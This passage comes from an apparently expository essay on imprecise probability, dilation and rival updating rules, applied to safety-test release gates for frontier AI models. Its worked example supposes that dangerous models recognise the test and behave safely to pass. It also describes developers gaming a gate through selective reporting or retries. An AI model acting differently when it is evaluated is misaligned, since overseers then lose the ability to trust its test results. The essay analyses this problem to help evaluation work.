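- Epistemic irrelevance means that the range for one event is the same after learning whether the other happened as it was before.
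- Epistemic independence means irrelevance in both directions.

These three conditions are equivalent for a single probability assignment with no probabilities of 0 or 1. For a set of assignments, complete stochastic independence implies the other two, but neither of them implies it.

Dilation can also run in only one direction. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accept Nielsen and Stewart's counterexample to their earlier condition, but point out that it contains dilation in the other direction. The test result doesn't dilate the estimate of the event, but learning whether the event happened dilates the estimate of the test result, from 25%–46% to either 20%–83% or 6%–89%. Their repaired condition specifies which event may be dilated and compares each member of the set with the ends of the old range, which brings it close to the definition of dilation. Dilation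 runs only one way in the worked example too. The test dilates the estimate of danger, but learning that the model is safe narrows the estimate of a clean result from 79.7%–80.2% to exactly 80%.

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation improper when the set leaves out something its owner knows about how the events are connected. They think someone who knows an announcement is irrelevant may build that into the set, and they do this for the two coins, which keeps the first at 1/2 after the announcement. This seems to give up more than they acknowledge, because if a single set gives the first coin 1/2 after both "match" and "no match", each of the four ways the coins can land has a probability of 1/4, and the mystery coin is fair after all. They also say they need a different construction for the reverse question of how the first toss bears on the announcement. A release gate has to use one set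 for all its questions, so it can't use this remedy.

They also defend the 1/2 with a betting game, in which you guess which face the matched coins show by flipping another fair coin. You break even on average whatever the bias. But you also break even this way when two tosses have an unknown connection, a case where they think dilation is reasonable. So breaking even shows that random guessing protects you from a bad bet, but it doesn't show that the announcement was irrelevant.

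Their diagnosis is more useful for AI evaluations than their remedy. They quote the philosopher Jim Joyce, who says that one event may be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because they interact in some unknown way. Before the test, an evaluator who knows nothing about evaluation awareness is in the second situation. To treat the result as independent of whether the model is dangerous, the evaluator would need grounds for thinking that dangerous and safe models produce each result at the same rate in every member of the set. In the worked example, that means a clean rate of exactly 80% for both. It is not enough to believe that the models that recognise the test and the models that fail it roughly cancel out, because that is a claim about an average.

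Such grounds are strongest when the model can't influence the mechanism that produces the result. A random number generator that picks which half of a question bank to use is a good candidate. Its choice is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, though the model's score on the chosen questions may be related. A crashed run provides weaker grounds, because a model that can interfere with its test environment might have caused the crash.

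Two events can be related even if learning one leaves the probability range for the other unchanged. Pedersen and Wheeler also have an example of this, adapted here to an automated grader that labels transcripts "safe" or "harmful". Suppose 30% of transcripts are clearly safe, 30% are clearly harmful, and the grader labels the other 40% by a rule nobody understands, which may depend on its previous label. The probability that the second transcript gets "safe" lies between 30% and 70%, and it still does after you see the first label. Yet the labels may be strongly connected. If they were completely independent, they would agree between 42% and 58% of the time. Under the unknown rule, they could agree anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time, so an evaluator who treats agreement as independent confirmation may be counting the effect of that rule twice.

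### What an immune set takes for granted

A developer can avoid dilation by adopting a density-ratio neighbourhood, but doing so assumes knowledge of how dangerous models behave under test. The choice of a mathematical form is an odd place to make that assumption. The form is easy to defend in the abstract, and each result moves the estimate in one direction. With reading A as the best guess and *k* = 1.1, a clean result opens the gate and a flag shuts it. But that set allows dangerous models a clean rate of only 47.6% to 52.4%, which excludes anything like reading B.

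Widening the neighbourhood to cover both readings does not solve the problem. Reading B gives zero probability to a dangerous model that the test flags, and no finite *k* can turn a positive probability into zero. If B is softened so that dangerous models test clean 99% of the time, a set that covers both readings needs a *k* of at least 9.95. Before any testing, the upper odds of danger are then 99 times the lower odds. With a central estimate of 1%, the probability of danger ranges from 0.1% to 9.1%, so the gate is already shut.

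The worked example has good evidence on how common danger is and poor evidence on how dangerous models behave when tested. In a density-ratio neighbourhood, the doubt about danger is always at least as large as the doubt about the test, so the developer has to overstate the doubt about danger or understate the doubt about the test. Listing the set's members row by row avoids this, but the test may then dilate the estimate.

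## Choosing how to update the set on a result

After a test result, the developer has to decide how to update the set. Every updated range so far came from prior-by-prior updating, but statisticians and philosophers have proposed several other rules. Most of them match Bayes' rule when the set has one member and give different answers when it has more. A model can therefore pass a release gate under one rule and fail it under another, even with the same set and result.

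### The models that could go either way

Of the 1,000 dangerous models in every 100,000, 500 test clean on both readings. The test flags the other 500 on reading A and clears them on reading B. The update rules differ in how they treat these 500.

Prior-by-prior updating lets them fall on either side. For a set like this one, its upper estimate after a result *r* has a short formula, which Gong and Meng credit to Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern:

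U(danger | *r*) = U(danger and *r*) ÷ [U(danger and *r*) + L(safe and *r*)]

The lower estimate uses the same formula with L and U swapped. Since 79.2% of all models are safe and test clean, the upper estimate after a clean result is 1% ÷ (1% + 79.2%), or 1.25%.

Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the members of the set that made the observed result most probable and applies Bayes' rule to those. A clean result has probability 79.7% on reading A and 80.2% on reading B, so the rule keeps B and the estimate becomes 1.25%. A flag has probability 20.3% on A and 19.8% on B, so the rule keeps A and the estimate becomes 2.46%. The estimate was 1% before the test, and it rises whatever the test finds because the rule in effect assigns the unsettled 500 to whichever result is observed.

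Dempster's rule, which appeared earlier as a way of combining experts, also works as an updating rule:

U(danger | *r*) = U(danger and *r*) ÷ U(*r*)

L(danger | *r*) = 1 − U(safe and *r*) ÷ U(*r*)

It also gives 1.25% and 2.46% here, with no width. The two rules agree because this set meets certain conditions under which Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that they coincide, as Grove and Halpern (2009) report in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*.

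The geometric rule is the mirror image of Dempster's. It divides lower estimates by lower estimates:

L(danger | *r*) = L(danger and *r*) ÷ L(*r*)

U(danger | *r*) = 1 − L(safe and *r*) ÷ L(*r*)

This leaves the unsettled 500 out of both groups.

| Rule | After a clean result | After a flag | Gate with a 1.2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0.63%–1.25% | 0%–2.46% | Shut after either |
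| Maximum likelihood, Dempster | 1.25% | 2.46% | Shut after either |
| Geometric | 0.63% | 0% | Open after either |

The geometric rule makes the developer certain that a flagged model is safe, which is hard to defend. The maximum-likelihood rule looks cautious by comparison, but only because the uncertainty in this example is about how dangerous models test. If instead dangerous models test clean exactly 50% of the time and the false-alarm rate is between 10% and 30%, prior-by-prior updating on a flag gives a 1.66%–4.81% probability that the model is dangerous. Maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule now pick the bottom of that range, because they adopt the 30% false-alarm rate, which makes a flag most probable. The geometric rule picks the top.

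### Sure loss and contraction

Gong and Meng have a name for an estimate that moves the same way whatever happens. A test incurs *sure loss* in an event E under a given updating rule if

L(E | *r*) > U(E) for every result *r*, or U(E | *r*) < L(E) for every result *r*.

The new range has to lie entirely on one side of the old one, and on the same side every time. In the worked example, maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule meet the first condition, since 1.25% and 2.46% are both above 1%. The geometric rule meets the second condition.

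Suppose a developer updates by maximum likelihood and bets on its own estimates. Before the test, it pays 989 for a ticket worth 1,000 if the model is safe, because the expected payout is 990. After the test, whatever the result, it pays 12 for a ticket worth 1,000 if the model is dangerous, because the expected payout is at least 12.47. It has now spent 1,001 on two tickets that together pay exactly 1,000, which is a sure loss. Nobody sells such tickets on frontier models, but the fault doesn't depend on a market. If the developer knows that the test will raise its estimate, it has no reason to wait for the test before raising it.

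In *contraction*, which Caprio and Seidenfeld call constriction, the range narrows from both ends whatever the test result. Gong and Meng find this as troubling as dilation. They ask why the analyst did not rule out certain values before the test if every possible result would rule them out.

In an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer and a wrestler are due to fight, and nobody has any idea who will win, so the boxer's chance ranges from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports whether the two events "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or tails and the wrestler won. Under Dempster's rule, the boxer's chance becomes exactly 1/2 whether or not they match. Prior-by-prior updating leaves the boxer's chance at 0 to 1 and dilates the coin's chance of heads, as in Pedersen and Wheeler's case of the two coins.

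Gong and Meng's theorems cover sets that contain every probability assignment compatible with their lower estimates, where those estimates satisfy L(E or F) ≥ L(E) + L(F) − L(E and F) for any two events. The worked example qualifies. For such sets:

- Prior-by-prior updating never incurs sure loss, just as it never contracts a range.
- Its range always contains the ranges from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. If either of those dilates an estimate, prior-by-prior updating does too.
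- If Dempster's rule incurs sure loss in one direction and the geometric rule in the other, prior-by-prior updating must dilate. The worked example is a case of this.
- If a two-result test dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it contracts the event under the geometric rule, and vice versa.

The choice of update rule can determine whether a result widens or narrows the range. In a made-up opinion poll, some respondents name their candidate, some name their party, some do both and some do neither, so one candidate's support lies between 30% and 70%. Once you learn a voter's party, whichever it is, the range becomes 17%–83% under prior-by-prior updating, 29%–71% under Dempster's rule and 33%–67% under the geometric rule.

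Another theorem shows that under complete ignorance, when an event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, neither prior-by-prior updating nor the geometric rule can narrow that range, however strong the evidence. Dempster's rule can, but it is open to sure loss. Gong and Meng conclude that anyone who insists on avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance has to reject all three rules. Maximum likelihood also learns from complete ignorance, but far too fast. If reading A is certainly right and the probability of danger could be anything, one clean result moves the estimate to 0% and one flag moves it to 100%.

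### What each rule assumes about the source of the result

Gong and Meng argue that choosing an updating rule means assuming something about how the information arose. Their main example is an old puzzle in which three prisoners await execution and the authorities have chosen one at random for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. A's chance of parole was 1/3 before the guard answered, and the puzzle is to work out what it is now.

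The answer depends on how often the guard would name B rather than C if A were the one with parole, which is not given in the story. If the guard has no preference, A's chance stays at 1/3. Prior-by-prior updating considers every possible preference and gives a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names. This is right when the guard names B only if the guard always names B when free to choose, and right when the guard names C only if the guard always names C, so no single preference makes both answers right. The geometric rule gives 0 in both cases and has the same defect.

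The same thing happens with the frontier model. After a clean result, maximum likelihood implies that dangerous models always recognise the test, and after a flag it implies that they never do. The criticism also partly applies to prior-by-prior updating, which Gong and Meng describe as "overfitting". Its upper estimate comes from reading B after a clean result and from reading A after a flag. Each estimate is correct for its own result, but no single member of the set produces both.

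In their preprint, Gong and Meng use the boxer and the wrestler again to show that different assumptions can suit different situations. If the witness saw both events and they happened to match, the report is no evidence about the boxer, and 0 to 1 is a sensible answer. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2. They credit the statistician Glenn Shafer with the point that an update only makes sense alongside a protocol, a description of what one could have learned as well as what one did learn. For a safety test, "this run raised an alarm" is like the report from the witness who saw both events. "This test catches dangerous models of this type" is a claim about how the test works, and a developer who knows it should take reading B out of the set.

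The choice of rule does not always matter. If prisoner A can swap fates with C after the guard names B, swapping can't lower A's chance of survival under any of the three rules, because A's chance is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2. The choice does matter in the worked example, where the gate opens under the geometric rule and stays shut under the others.

### Discarding members that predicted badly

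Prior-by-prior updating drops a member of the set only if it assigned the result zero probability. Alpha Cut discards every member that assigned the result a probability below α times the highest that any member assigned, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. The analyst chooses α between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating.

In the worked example, Alpha Cut with α = 0.75 discards no members of the set. The members' probabilities range from 19.8% to 20.3% for a flag and from 79.7% to 80.2% for a clean result, so α would have to be above 97.5% to discard anything after a flag and above 99.4% after a clean result. Readings A and B differ sharply on dangerous models, but 99% of models are safe, so one run on one model gives almost no evidence about which reading is right.

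Alpha Cut is more useful when the evidence comes from models known to be dangerous. Suppose each member of the set is certain of one rate at which dangerous models test clean, somewhere between 50% and 100%, and the developer tests ten models that it has deliberately made dangerous. Five come out clean. Prior-by-prior updating eliminates the rate of exactly 100% but leaves rates arbitrarily close to it, so the risk range for the next model hardly changes. Philosophers call this inertia. Alpha Cut, applied to the ten results together with α = 0.75, keeps only rates from 50% to about 62%. A clean result on a new model then gives a risk of 0.63%–0.77% and opens the gate, while a flag gives 1.89%–2.46% and shuts it. The test is useful again, provided that the ten models behave like real dangerous ones.

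*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) compares Alpha Cut with prior-by-prior updating, standard Bayesian updating of a single distribution, and an approach called Calibration. It uses simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at a randomly drawn price. Each test ran for 1,000 games, and the coin biases used were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Players with sets of distributions chose bets by weighting their best-case expected payoff by 3/4 and their worst-case expected payoff by 1/4.

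Alpha Cut, with α = 0.75, earned no more than prior-by-prior updating. Both earned about as much as the standard Bayesian when the coin was fairly balanced, and less when the bias was 0.1 or 0.9. A variant that picked one Alpha Cut interval based on whether heads or tails had been more common did well at extreme biases but badly at moderate ones. In an earlier study by members of the same team, Calibration matched the standard Bayesian even though it started from a range of 0 to 1.

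The ranking transfers poorly to release gates. The players had thousands of tosses to learn from, faced roughly symmetrical stakes and leaned towards the best case, whereas a gate decision rests on the worst case of a lopsided bet. Peden and colleagues' objections to Alpha Cut carry over better. After a single toss lands heads, Alpha Cut's range for the chance of heads becomes 74%–99%, which excludes a fair coin. It also trims the ranges for heads and tails separately, so a player can pay 0.6 for a bet on heads and 0.6 for a bet on tails, and lose 0.2 for certain.

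Another of their objections depends on how one applies the cut. They point out that a player who starts from complete ignorance and sees 200 heads in a row stays at 75%–100%, because their simulated version trims the range for the next toss. If the player instead judges every possible bias on all 200 tosses at once, only biases above 99.8% remain.

Calibration, which goes back to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, takes its ranges from statistics about groups to which the case belongs. If one statistic's range contains another's, the method uses the narrower range. If neither contains the other, the statistics conflict, and it uses the one with more specific information. For the coin, the statistics are confidence intervals. At the setting that performed best, the interval after a single toss of heads runs from 25% to 100%. Calibration never rejects a fair coin after one toss, and it learns quickly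 from long runs. Its main weakness, which it shares with Alpha Cut, is that a series of bets over time can leave its user with a guaranteed loss.

Those rules give an odd answer in the worked example. The rate of dangerous models is 1% among all such models and 0.63%–1.25% among those that test clean. The wider range contains 1%, so the two don't conflict and the estimate stays at 1%. The same happens after a flag. Calibration therefore ignores any test that dilates the estimate. The gate stays open, but that decision can depend on a small difference in how often dangerous models could test clean. If they could do so at most 79% of the time, the range after a flag would be 1.05%–2.46%. That range excludes 1%, so it would replace the 1% estimate and the gate would close. If the maximum were 81%, the range would be 0.95%–2.46%, so the estimate would remain 1% and the gate would stay open.

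### Why the usual arguments do not settle the matter

The case for Bayes' rule is strong when there is a single probability assignment. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen derived the rule from two modest requirements: one should give a fact probability 1 after learning it, and describing the situation in finer or coarser terms should make no difference. Grove and Halpern found that, for sets of probability assignments, the same requirements are far from enough to single out prior-by-prior updating.

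They list seven rules that satisfy both, including maximum likelihood. Another rule replaces the old set with every assignment that gives the observed fact a probability of 1, which would make the estimate of danger in the worked example 0%–100%. A third, constraining, keeps only the members of the old set that already gave the fact a probability of 1. No member gave a clean result a probability of 1, so the new set would be empty.

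Grove and Halpern needed seven requirements to force prior-by-prior updating, and they concede that the longer list is less compelling. The most contentious addition requires updating a set to give the same answer as updating each member alone and pooling the results. This forbids comparing members with one another, as maximum likelihood and Alpha Cut do. Someone who thinks a member should count for less when it predicts badly has no reason to accept this requirement. Even Grove and Halpern think maximum likelihood may suit some circumstances.

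A more persuasive requirement is that two pieces of evidence should give the same answer whether they are applied together or one at a time, in either order. Maximum likelihood updating can violate this requirement. Suppose the developer runs the test twice on one model, dangerous models test clean at some fixed rate, and one run is clean while the other is a flag. If the clean result comes first, the rule keeps only reading B, and the flag then lowers the estimate to 0%. If the flag comes first, the rule keeps only reading A, and the estimate is 1.55% after the clean result. The order of the results would therefore determine whether the gate opens. Prior-by-prior updating gives 0%–1.55% in either order.

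Prior-by-prior updating also avoids sure loss, and Gong and Meng note that many authors consider it the only proper rule for that reason. But someone who never changed the estimate would avoid sure loss too, so the argument rules out less than it seems to. Economists have added the requirement that an update be consistent with the plan made before the test. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff designed rules to meet this requirement, and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed for which sets prior-by-prior updating meets it.

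### When the result comes from a safety test

A developer may choose which safety test result to report. Suppose it runs the test twice and reports a clean result if either run was clean. Safe models then earn a clean report 96% of the time, and dangerous ones between 75% and 100% of the time. The correct range after a clean report is 0.78%–1.04%, but a regulator who assumed a single run would calculate 0.63%–1.25%. The correct range is narrower because the report is weaker evidence, and this narrower range opens the gate. If the developer retried until the model passed, it would always report a clean result, and the estimate would stay at 1% no matter how dangerous the model was. None of the rules corrects for this by itself. As Shafer's point about protocols implies, the regulator has to update on the fact that the developer reported a clean result, which requires knowing how many runs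 took place. If the reporting policy is unknown, the set needs members for each possible policy, so that the estimate reflects that uncertainty after prior-by-prior updating.

When a developer repeats a test, the answer can depend on how the developer groups the runs. This is a strong reason against maximum likelihood, and against Alpha Cut if the developer trims the set after every run. Applied once to all the data, Alpha Cut has an advantage over prior-by-prior updating when the repeated tests are on models known to be dangerous, because those results can then narrow the uncertainty about the test. The choice of α matters a great deal in that case, and the developer should fix it before seeing any results.

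If the model may have recognised the test, evaluators don't know how the result came about, as with the guard's answer to the prisoner. Prior-by-prior updating suits this case best because it keeps both readings after either result. In the worked example, maximum likelihood leads to the same gate decision, but it gives a single figure that hides the disagreement. The geometric rule and Calibration both open the gate after a flag, without evidence about the model's behaviour to justify it.

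Bayes' rule needs a definite result, but sometimes the result is in doubt, for example when a grader can't tell whether a transcript shows harmful behaviour. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by how probable each result now seems. *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (Caprio and Gong, 2021) extends this to sets of probabilities, with weights that blend the earlier probabilities with observed frequencies.

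In the worked example, a developer who is 95% sure that the result was clean can average each member's estimates for a clean result and a flag, weighting them 95% and 5%. This gives a range of 0.72%–1.18%, which opens the gate. A developer who is certain that the result was clean gets 0.63%–1.25%, which shuts it. The 5% chance of a flag lowers the upper estimate because, on reading B, a flag would prove that the model is safe. A developer could therefore get a model through the gate by grading its transcripts less carefully.

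## Whether to accept the wider range

In the worked example, prior-by-prior updating on a clean result widens the estimate of danger from exactly 1% to 0.63%–1.25%, and the gate shuts. The developer may well object, because the model has passed a safety test and the risk is now less certain than before. The developer can accept the wider range, go back to 1%, or conclude that 1% was more precise than its evidence justified.

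| Response | Before the test | After a clean result | Gate with a 1.2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the wider range | 1% | 0.63%–1.25% | Open before, shut after |
| Go back to the old estimate | 1% | 1% | Open throughout |
| Treat the old estimate as too precise | At least 0.63%–1.25% | At least 0.63%–1.25% | Shut throughout |

### White's coin

Roger White thinks dilation discredits ranges altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case he used in 2010. Someone picks a claim you know nothing about, such as that a certain village has a bakery. They find out whether it is true, write the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, and paint the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Then they toss it, and it lands with "there is a bakery" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

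Before the toss, your estimate of heads was 1/2. Now the coin shows heads if and only if the village has a bakery, so your estimates of the two should be equal. If you were 90% sure of the bakery, you should be 90% sure of heads. If you have no idea, and your range for the bakery runs from 0 to 1, your range for heads does too. Your range would have widened in the same way if the coin had landed the other way up.

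White has two complaints. One is that the side facing up seems irrelevant to a fair toss when you know nothing about the village. This complaint rests on the mistake about independence that Pedersen and Wheeler diagnosed in the two-coin version. The philosophers Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that people find it odd to learn an "if and only if" statement even when they hold single probabilities. For example, someone who is 90% sure of the bakery may be surprised to become 90% sure of heads.

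The other complaint is harder to answer. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, your opinion today should match the opinion you expect to hold later, provided you expect to learn more and reason well. You know before the toss that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, so by this principle it should be 0 to 1 already, even though you know the coin is fair.

### Opinion loss without ranges

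In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern ask whether using ranges causes dilation. They use no numerical probabilities and assume only that people can judge one claim at least as likely as another, or decline to compare the two. Their example has a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, black on one side and grey on the other. You judge heads and tails equally likely, and you decline to compare black with grey. Someone tosses both coins and tells you whether they "match", meaning heads with black or tails with grey.

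If you hear "match" and still judge heads and tails equally likely, you must have judged heads-with-black and tails-with-grey equally likely beforehand, because those are the only ways to match. The first is heads without grey, and the second is grey without heads. By a weak rule of consistency, if these are equally likely, then so are heads and grey. By the same steps, tails and black are equally likely. Since you also judge heads and tails equally likely, black and grey must be equally likely, which is the comparison you declined to make. So after hearing "match", you have to give up your judgment that heads and tails are equally likely, and the same is true after hearing "no match".

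Dropping the consistency rule makes things worse. Eva and Stern show that without it, if you keep your opinion after learning "match", you must lose it after learning only that the second coin landed grey, which has nothing to do with the fair coin.

They see three ways out, and each corresponds to one of the developer's options:

- You can decline to compare heads and tails from the start, despite knowing that the coin is fair. The old estimate was then too precise.
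- You can judge black and grey equally likely. "Match" then tells you nothing about the fair coin, and the old estimate survives.
- You can give up the reflection principle, at least in part, and accept the loss of opinion.

Eva and Stern don't choose between them, but their result weakens White's charge, because anyone who wants to suspend judgement about the second coin faces the puzzle, whether or not they use sets of probabilities.

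Eva and Stern's argument for accepting the wider range is weaker for a release gate than for the fair coin. If you know that the first coin favours heads, their rules let you keep judging heads more likely than tails after either report, while a set of probabilities does not. A release gate depends on a similarly unequal comparison, because before the test the developer judges danger less likely than an event with a 1.2% chance. After either result, the developer's set of probabilities no longer supports that judgment, but Eva and Stern have not shown that every reasonable way of thinking would require giving it up.

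### Whether the first estimate was too precise

The argument for revising the 1% is that the developer should defer to its better-informed future self. After the test, it will have all its current evidence plus one more result, and it already knows roughly what it will then think. Both possible ranges, 0.63%–1.25% and 0%–2.46%, contain every figure between 0.63% and 1.25%. So whatever the result, the developer will be unable to say whether danger is more or less likely than, for example, a 0.8% event or a 1.2% event. If it should defer to that future view, its range today should cover at least 0.63%–1.25%. That range would shut the gate before the test, so the developer would not need to run it.

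The problem is that the same reasoning applies again to the wider range. Suppose the developer adopts 0.63%–1.25% as its starting range and still has no idea which clean rate goes with which danger figure. The test dilates that range too, to about 0.4%–1.6% after a clean result and 0%–3.1% after a flag. If the developer defers again, it starts from 0.4%–1.6%, which the test also dilates. Each repetition multiplies the upper odds of danger by 1.25, and the process settles only at a range of 0% to 100%, so the developer would end up completely ignorant of the risk without having learned anything.

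Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, offer a separate reason not to widen in advance. They use "dilating" to mean moving from a single probability to a range that contains it without new evidence, whereas dilation by a test is a response to the test's result. They ask whether someone who cares only about being accurate could do this. The usual measures of accuracy, which score how close a belief is to the truth, can't rule it out, and some also allow narrowing a range to a single probability within it without new evidence. Under those measures, someone who gives intelligent aliens a 10% chance but would enjoy believing in them could widen to 0%–100% and then narrow to 90%.

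Builes and colleagues judge beliefs instead by the guesses they permit when someone has to choose between two claims. A person who gives rain a 40% chance and has to guess between "it will rain" and "this fair coin will land heads" should guess heads. If they widen their estimate to 30%–70%, either guess becomes permissible. The paper proves that, in general, a range permits every guess that a single probability inside it permits, plus others that are less likely to be true according to that probability. So a person who has a precise opinion and wants to guess correctly has a reason to keep it.

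They leave open what to say about someone whose opinion is already a set, as the developer's is. But every member of the developer's set gives danger a probability of 1%, so the argument still applies to that question. If the developer had to guess either that the model is dangerous or that a ticket with a 1.1% chance will win, the ticket would be the better guess according to every member. Widening the range to 0.63%–1.25% before the test would permit the developer to guess that the model is dangerous, even though every member makes that the worse guess.

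The developer should conclude that 1% was too precise in one situation, when that estimate came from the test now in doubt. This could easily happen in safety testing. Suppose the developer had run the test on many earlier models and flagged 20.3% of them. If the test flags 20% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones, that implies 1% of the models were dangerous. If it flags only 25% of dangerous models, the same 20.3% implies 6%. So a developer who worries that models recognise the test can't hold the 1% fixed while varying the clean rate. In the worked example the figure is 1% on every reading, so it has to come from some other kind of evidence.

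### Going back to the old estimate

If independent evidence supports the 1% estimate, the developer could argue that a result nobody knows how to interpret should not replace a figure everybody accepts.

Henry Kyburg, whose work lies behind Calibration, defended a general rule of this sort and argued over it with the philosopher Isaac Levi in the late 1970s. In one of their examples, you know that Petersen is a Swede and exactly what share of Swedes are Protestant. You then learn that he lives in Malmö, where you know the share only as a range around the national figure. Kyburg would keep the national figure as the probability that Petersen is Protestant, since the local statistics don't contradict it and are less informative. Levi replied that before you learned where Petersen lived, you would have given the range as the probability that he was Protestant supposing he lived in Malmö, so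 you should give the same range once you learn that he does. Kyburg accepted that his rule conflicted with Bayesian updating here, and thought his rule should take precedence.

Levi's reply seems stronger when a developer has to defend its estimate to someone else. Before the test, a regulator can ask how likely the model is to be dangerous if it tests clean, and the developer's set of probabilities gives 0.63%–1.25%. If the model does test clean and the developer then says 1%, the developer has changed its answer to the same question without learning anything relevant.

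The developer could avoid the inconsistency by assuming beforehand that dangerous models pass the test 80% of the time, as safe ones do. This assumption is coherent, but it means the result gives no evidence about whether a model is dangerous, so the developer would have no reason to run the test.

The 80% has no obvious source. In the coin case, you could treat black and grey as equally likely by symmetry, but Eva and Stern object that this kind of reasoning leads to absurd results. If you know nothing about two claims *p* and *q*, you can treat "*p*", "*q* without *p*" and "neither" as equally likely. You can also treat the four combinations of *p* and *q* as equally likely. Together, these make *p* exactly as likely as *p* and *q* both being true.

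In the worked example, giving readings A and B equal weight does not preserve the old estimate. The clean rate for dangerous models is then 75%, and the estimate becomes 0.94% after a clean result, which opens the gate, and 1.25% after a flag, which shuts it. Someone who prefers a single probability to a range, as White does, therefore has an ordinary informative test, and whether the gate opens after a given result depends on the chosen weights.

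An argument by Builes and colleagues appears to let the developer return to 1% after a clean result. They argue that accuracy gives you no reason to keep a range, because holding one mostly means lacking opinions, and a lack of opinion doesn't rule anything out. You may therefore settle on any estimate in the range, even without new evidence. But the developer could equally pick 0.63% or 1.25%, and a company that wants to release its product has an incentive to pick a low number.

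They acknowledge that someone who dislikes unknown odds may have a practical reason not to narrow the range, although they reject decision rules of that kind. A developer that uses the worst-case rule is in this position. With the full range, release is worth −0.05 in the worst case, so holding is better. Release is worth 0.2 if the developer settles on 1% and 0.57 if it settles on 0.63%, so a gate that let it settle on a single figure would not constrain it.

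### The case for accepting it

Defenders of dilation point out that a range leaves out most of the information in the set of probabilities it summarizes. In their view, the clean result only revealed an uncertainty that was already in the developer's set.

Each member of the set also obeys the reflection principle. On reading A, the developer has a 79.7% chance of moving to 0.63% and a 20.3% chance of moving to 2.46%, which average to 1%. On reading B, it has an 80.2% chance of moving to 1.25% and otherwise moves to zero, which also averages to 1%. Any violation appears only when someone looks at the range and ignores which member gives which estimate.

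James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, bases his answer to White on this. In the coin case, as Eva and Stern report it, the range for heads is 0 to 1 after either report, but the opinions behind it differ. Every member of the set gives heads the same probability as black after "match" and the same probability as grey after "no match". So there is no single future opinion to defer to today. In the worked example, the difference shows in the ranges themselves, with Reading B supplying the upper estimate after a clean result and the lower one after a flag.

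Eva and Stern are not fully persuaded. If you know that you will later decline to compare heads with tails, they still feel some pull to decline now, whatever else you will think. They suggest a narrower exception. Ignoring a definite judgement that you know you will reach looks plainly wrong, because you are refusing your future self's advice. But if your future self has no idea how the two compare, it gives you no advice to ignore. They admit that this argument has a weakness, because your future self is clueless as a result of having more evidence than you do. They are also less comfortable with the exception when you now think one claim is strictly more likely than another, since knowing that this opinion won't last seems to count against it. The developer is in this situation with the 1.2% limit. But acting on this worry leads back to widening the range without end.

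Some defenders also say that a wider range reflects a change in the weight of the evidence, meaning how much evidence there is rather than which way it points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading widths this way. A range can be narrow without much evidence, as with the fair coin, whose probability of 1/2 is exact because of a symmetry. The developer also has no less evidence after the test than before it.

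The question has changed. Before the test, the developer wanted to know how often models like this one are dangerous, and it had good evidence on that. Now it wants to know how often models that pass this test are dangerous. That depends on how often dangerous models pass, and the developer has little evidence on that. The 1% estimate was a good answer to the earlier question, so it was not a mistake to hold it.

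Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the field, was also untroubled by belief inertia, in which someone who starts with a range of 0 to 1 stays there whatever they learn. He thought a starting point that assumes nothing naturally leads to a useless answer, and noted that slightly more definite starting points can lead to reasonable ones. Likewise, if 0.63%–1.25% seems too wide, the developer should reconsider whether dangerous models could really pass up to 100% of the time, because that assumption produces the 1.25%. If the developer can't rule it out, they should record the wider range.

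### What people do with ambiguous messages

Economists have tested whether people respond to such information as the standard models predict. Shishkin and Ortoleva ran the experiment closest to the worked example, reported in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019). They recruited 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89. Each participant could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, and stated what certain sum the bet was worth to them. In another round, a computer first announced a colour for the ball. Whether the announcement was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips, which were of two colours in unknown proportions.

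If the message could be true anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, any message widens the chance of either colour from exactly 50% to a range of 20%–80%. A risk-neutral participant who uses the worst-case rule would then cut the value of the bet from $10 to $4. Prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood both predict a cut. People who like unknown odds should raise their valuation instead.

Shishkin and Ortoleva classed 35 participants as averse to unknown odds by comparing their bets on urns with known and unknown mixtures. Of these, 57% did not change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. How strongly participants disliked unknown odds did not reliably predict how they reacted. Of the 17 who liked unknown odds, 59% raised their valuations, and the average valuation across the whole group rose by $2.20. The published version, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), reports the same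 pattern.

One explanation is that people who dislike unknown odds ignore messages that could only make them worse off. Participants had to click on the announced colour, so they had seen it, and those who liked unknown odds did respond. Another explanation is that those who disliked unknown odds settled on a plan before the message and stuck to it. Under either explanation, we don't know what probability of red they would have given if asked. A person could have widened their range to 20%–80% and still stated the same price, and the experiment would not have detected this.

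Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found some of the response that Shishkin and Ortoleva had looked for. Their 119 students in Mannheim and Düsseldorf guessed a number between 0 and 100 and earned less the further off they were. The students always learned from a message whether the number was below 50. If it was above, they also saw one of two symbols indicating which side of a known threshold it fell on. A ball drawn from an urn determined which symbol meant which side, and some participants did not know the mixture in the urn.

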